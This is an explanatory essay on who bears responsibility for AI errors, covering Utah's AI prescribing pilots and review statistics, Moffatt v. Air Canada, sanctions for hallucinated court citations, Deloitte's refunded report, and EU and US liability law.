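An incident log records the errors that checks missed, and it should also include those that somebody caught in time. It helps an organisation estimate p and L, which are otherwise guesses. Public logs are slower, and a hospital that needs to warn its staff about a wrong dose can't wait months for an entry. The AI Incident Database (2026) dates one case of invented court citations to October 20, 2025, but its editors created the entry on July 6, 2026, more than eight months later.

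### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health writes patients' first prescriptions for acne. The pilot uses several of these checks in turn, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and after that a physician checks a weekly sample. The pilot lasts a year and covers only treatments applied to the skin, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026).

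Suppose the physician finds no errors in the first 100 cases. If the true error rate were 3%, the chance of a clean run that long would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. Statisticians usually treat anything less likely than that as ruled out, so the clean run is evidence that the rate is below about 3%, but it can't show that the rate is 1% or zero. In general, the highest rate r still compatible with n clean cases satisfies

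(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

and since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, r is roughly 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

| Cases with no errors | True error rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% |
| 500 | about 0.6% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% |

If the service grew to 50,000 patients, an error rate of 0.6% would mean 300 wrong prescriptions. That may be acceptable for acne creams, since most mistakes would cause a rash or do nothing. The short list of permitted treatments probably protects patients more than the staged review does, because it limits the harm an error can do. The same 500 error-free cases would be poor evidence for letting an AI system prescribe blood thinners.

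The rule of three also assumes that the cases are independent and that the reviewer catches every error. A hundred teenagers with mild acne test the system on much the same problem, so they provide less evidence than a hundred varied patients. If the physician notices only half of the errors, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2% even after 500 cases with no errors found. If the company changes the model after the 400th patient, much of the earlier record no longer applies.

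How well the last stage works depends on how many prescriptions the physician checks. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, 1% of them are wrong, and the physician checks 20 each week. The weekly chance of finding an error is about 18%, so the first one would turn up after five or six weeks on average. By then, about 55 patients would have received a wrong prescription.

Other pilots in Utah have longer trial periods. In one that the state's Department of Commerce describes, physicians review the first 250 cases beforehand and the next 1,000 afterwards, with agreement above 98% in the first stage and 99% in the second. Agreement just above 98% means four disagreements in 250 cases, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 3.6%.

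The company Doctronic has had an AI system renewing existing prescriptions in Utah since January 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, in early results, the system advised renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Without the review, about one recommended renewal in eleven would have gone out against a physician's judgement. The physician may have been wrong in some of those cases, so this isn't the system's error rate. The sample was also small, and the reviewers worked for the company, which gave them some reason to agree.

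### What tired reviewers miss

Reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for a particular kind of object. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Doctors reading patient records may do better or worse, but they probably also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which fits the older research on automation bias. Reviewing a good AI system is much like searching the second set of images, because the system rarely makes errors.

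The time a physician spends on each case also matters. Reviewing 400 cases takes under three and a half hours at 30 seconds each and more than 33 hours at five minutes each, yet both count as physician review.

Someone who checks a prescription quickly will catch a dose ten times too high, but is much less likely to notice that a question wasn't asked. For example, some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy. If the AI system didn't ask about pregnancy and the patient didn't mention it, the record looks complete and the prescription normal.

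An organisation can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors among the real cases. Airports test security staff this way, projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, d is about 60%, though the planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. This would be one of the most useful measurements for a regulator assessing a scheme like Utah's.

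### An airline and its chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that travellers could apply for the discount after their trip, within 90 days of the ticket's date. The answer linked to Air Canada's page on bereavement travel, where the policy excluded applications made after travel.

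Moffatt bought two flights, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the discount within a week but didn't get it. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay.

The claim was for *negligent misrepresentation*. To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave false or misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on this information and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline is responsible for everything on its website.

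Rivers also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have followed the link. Air Canada hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another, or how they would know which part to trust. Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees.

The award seems to be $20 too low. The two fares add up to $1,640.36, but the decision gives the total as $1,630.36. It also puts the reduced price of the first flight at $474.23, although the amounts listed for it add up to $464.23. People can make mistakes like this without AI, and checking the addition with a calculator would have caught it.

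PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) treats the case as the moment when companies' legal exposure became clear. That is a lot of weight to give a small-claims decision, which doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada also argued its case badly, relying on terms in its passenger contract that it didn't provide to the tribunal, so a better-prepared company might do better. It didn't explain how the chatbot worked either, and a chatbot from November 2022 may not have been a language model. But Rivers's reasoning doesn't depend on that, because he saw no difference between a chatbot and an ordinary web page.

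### Invented citations in court

Lawyers get less sympathy than airline passengers because checking sources is part of their job. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions about AI hallucinations in court filings. On October 12, 2026, it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

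Charlotin counts cases in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, whether or not a lawyer was punished, plus a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. Some courts only gave a warning. People representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. Vaquill found a professional sanction marked in only 116 of the lawyers' entries. The lawyers' entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. Some of that growth must come from judges and opponents looking harder, and nobody knows how many invented citations go unnoticed.

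*LNU v. Blanche* (2026), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, shows how such a case can happen in a firm that had rules against it. An immigration lawyer, Mike Singh Sethi, signed a brief for three asylum seekers that cited two nonexistent cases and attributed invented or misplaced quotations to real ones. Unlicensed law graduates had written the brief. The firm banned generative AI and told the graduates to check their citations. Sethi and his colleague William Rounds reviewed the drafts, but they admitted that they "do not normally vet citations". The firm's process therefore had two stages of review, but no licensed lawyer had read the cases.

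The government's lawyers didn't point out the false citations in their reply either. Rounds noticed them while preparing for the hearing. The firm called them typing errors and offered two real cases instead, which didn't support the argument. At the hearing, Rounds denied three times that anybody had used AI, then conceded it was possible. Both lawyers later accepted it was probable.

The clients won their appeal, but the court suspended both men from practising before it for six months and, as Vaquill reports, fined each of them $2,500. It said that Sethi committed the breach by signing and filing the brief, because a signature confirms that the lawyer has reviewed it. Using AI had broken no rule, and it would have made little difference if a person had invented the cases. The judges said they might have been more lenient if the lawyers had been open about where the invented cases came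 from.

Checking whether a case exists costs $10 if it takes two minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. The median payment listed in the American entries that involve lawyers is $3,000, so a lawyer who is certain to get caught saves money by looking up every citation if more than one in 300 is invented. If only one invented citation in ten is discovered, the threshold is one in 30. This calculation leaves out the client's losses.

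Checking whether a real case supports an argument takes longer than checking whether the case exists. The Ninth Circuit judges think that citing real cases for things they don't say may do more damage in the long run than citing invented ones, because finding these errors requires close reading. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which tools made for lawyers still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieve real documents. Those tests date from 2024, so current tools may do better.

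Other rulings in 2026 also held people responsible for AI errors. A magistrate judge in California fined a lawyer mainly for failing to supervise a colleague who had filed invented citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026). The law firm Steptoe reports that a judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers from a dispute over fees after both sides filed invented citations. The Mississippi case suggests that opposing lawyers are a weak check on each other's citations when both sides take the same shortcut.

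A lawyer's mistake can also hurt the client. In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court fined lawyer Stephen Aarons $5,000 over a brief containing witnesses and police testimony that ChatGPT had invented, according to *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Aarons said it was an honest mistake. His client was appealing against a life sentence and now has a different lawyer.

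Courts disagree about whether they need new rules. The Fifth Circuit (2026), another federal appeals court, considered and rejected a special rule on AI after several commenters pointed out that lawyers must already file accurate information. UNC Law Library describes a court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. An extra signature probably adds little, since Sethi had already signed.

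### A refunded report

Consultants have a similar problem. In 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of the roughly A$440,000 it had charged the Australian government for a report. The report was about a computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss appointments or other obligations. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, had noticed that it cited academic works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

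Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the team had used an OpenAI model. Deloitte admitted that some references were wrong but didn't say publicly that AI had caused the errors. The government department said that the report's recommendations stood. They may be sound, but readers needed accurate references to judge that for themselves. The refund covered part of what the government had paid. An outsider had checked the report without being hired to do so.

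### Claims against developers

In those cases, the airline, the lawyers and the consultants paid for what they had published or filed. Suing the company that built the model is harder. In May 2025, OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI*, the first major American ruling on defamation by a chatbot. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist doubted the claim, found it was false and never published it.

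The Georgia judge dismissed Walters's claim because ChatGPT's warnings and the journalist's own doubts meant that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the statement as fact. The judge also found that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was careless or that he had suffered any loss. The ruling is therefore little guide to what would happen if an employer believed such a statement and turned somebody down for a job.

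A lawsuit over medical advice may test a developer's liability more directly. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reported on it in October 2026. David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor. He says he was hospitalized with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it, and argues that OpenAI broke California law. No court has established these claims. Even if the conversations took place as he describes, he would probably have to show that the advice caused his illness, which could be difficult because he was already seeking help with his mental health.

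### What EU and US law require

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates how companies build and present their systems. Article 50 requires them to inform users and make AI-generated content identifiable, as Blanchard and colleagues explain, though. A labelled answer can still be false. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, Article 14 requires a design that lets human overseers stay aware of automation bias. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

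Other laws govern compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, the harm and the link between them, but not carelessness. A company can't escape liability with a disclaimer. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not purely financial losses like Moffatt's.

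The EU's new Product Liability Directive may not cover wrong advice at all, because its preamble states that information is not a product. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. In 2021, the EU's highest court held under the old directive that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. Courts will eventually have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong dose is a fault in the software or just information, like the horseradish advice. The first view seems more natural, since the software generates the dose, but developers can cite the preamble to argue for the second.

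In the United States, most of these disputes fall under state law. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* describes Utah's AI act as clarifying businesses' liability when they use AI. Under that act, a business can't defend itself by blaming its AI for a false statement. Since January 2026, California has barred the similar defence that the AI acted autonomously. Both laws rule out the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. Section 230, a federal law, protects websites from liability for what other people post, but it is unsettled whether it covers text that a company's own model generates.

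Utah has also loosened its rules for some companies. It agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic for the pilot on renewing prescriptions, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent the state a letter of concern in April, which 11 of its 14 members signed, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the state's approach a flawed playbook.

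The state replies to such criticism that these agreements are temporary, produce evidence and don't endorse the technology. They can also include compensation for users and fines. They are a reasonable way to gather evidence, provided that patients know who will pay if a renewal harms them. The company has no medical licence, so it can't lose one for wrongly renewing a prescription, as a doctor can.

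### Is it fair to make users check?

Most chatbots come with a warning that they can make mistakes and that users should check the answers. Developers have good reasons for leaving this to users. Only the user knows what the answer is for, which other medicines they take, or how serious a mistake would be. Developers can't have experts review answers to questions nobody has asked yet. If they had to pay for every error, they might refuse most medical and legal questions, which would most hurt people with no doctor or lawyer.

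On the other side, general warnings have had weak and mixed effects in experiments, and people often ask a chatbot because they don't know enough to judge the answer. Following the warning also undercuts the main reason for using a chatbot, since it saves no time if checking an answer takes as long as finding it some other way. The same objection applies to Meta's remark that its engineer should have known better, though an engineer is far better able to check an answer than most people.

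Blanchard and colleagues conclude that disclaimers seem to give organisations only limited legal protection, and that responsibility depends more on how they verify the AI's output. *Moffatt* and the citation cases support this, but *Walters* partly contradicts it, since OpenAI's warnings helped it win. The outcomes may differ because Air Canada was describing its own policy. It knew the right answer and could have corrected the chatbot for everyone.

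The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. Suppose 20,000 customers a year ask an airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. If each spends three minutes checking the answer, they spend 1,000 hours in total, while an employee could correct the chatbot in an afternoon. The company should therefore be responsible for checking what its chatbot says about its own rules and prices. A lawyer should be responsible for checking a court filing, because the lawyer chose the argument and charges for the work.

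Responsibility for personal advice from a general chatbot is hard to assign because neither the developer nor the user can easily check the advice. A sensible compromise would hold developers responsible for serious errors that they knew about or could have found with ordinary testing, particularly errors that the model repeats to everyone who asks. This is close to the "negligent falsehoods" standard that Evans and colleagues proposed. Developers can also make checking easier for every user (lowering k), for instance by linking each claim to the passage that supports it. The duty to check would still be harder for some users to meet than others. About 59% of the American entries in Charlotin's database involve people without a lawyer. They can look up whether a case exists, but many would struggle to tell whether it supports their argument.
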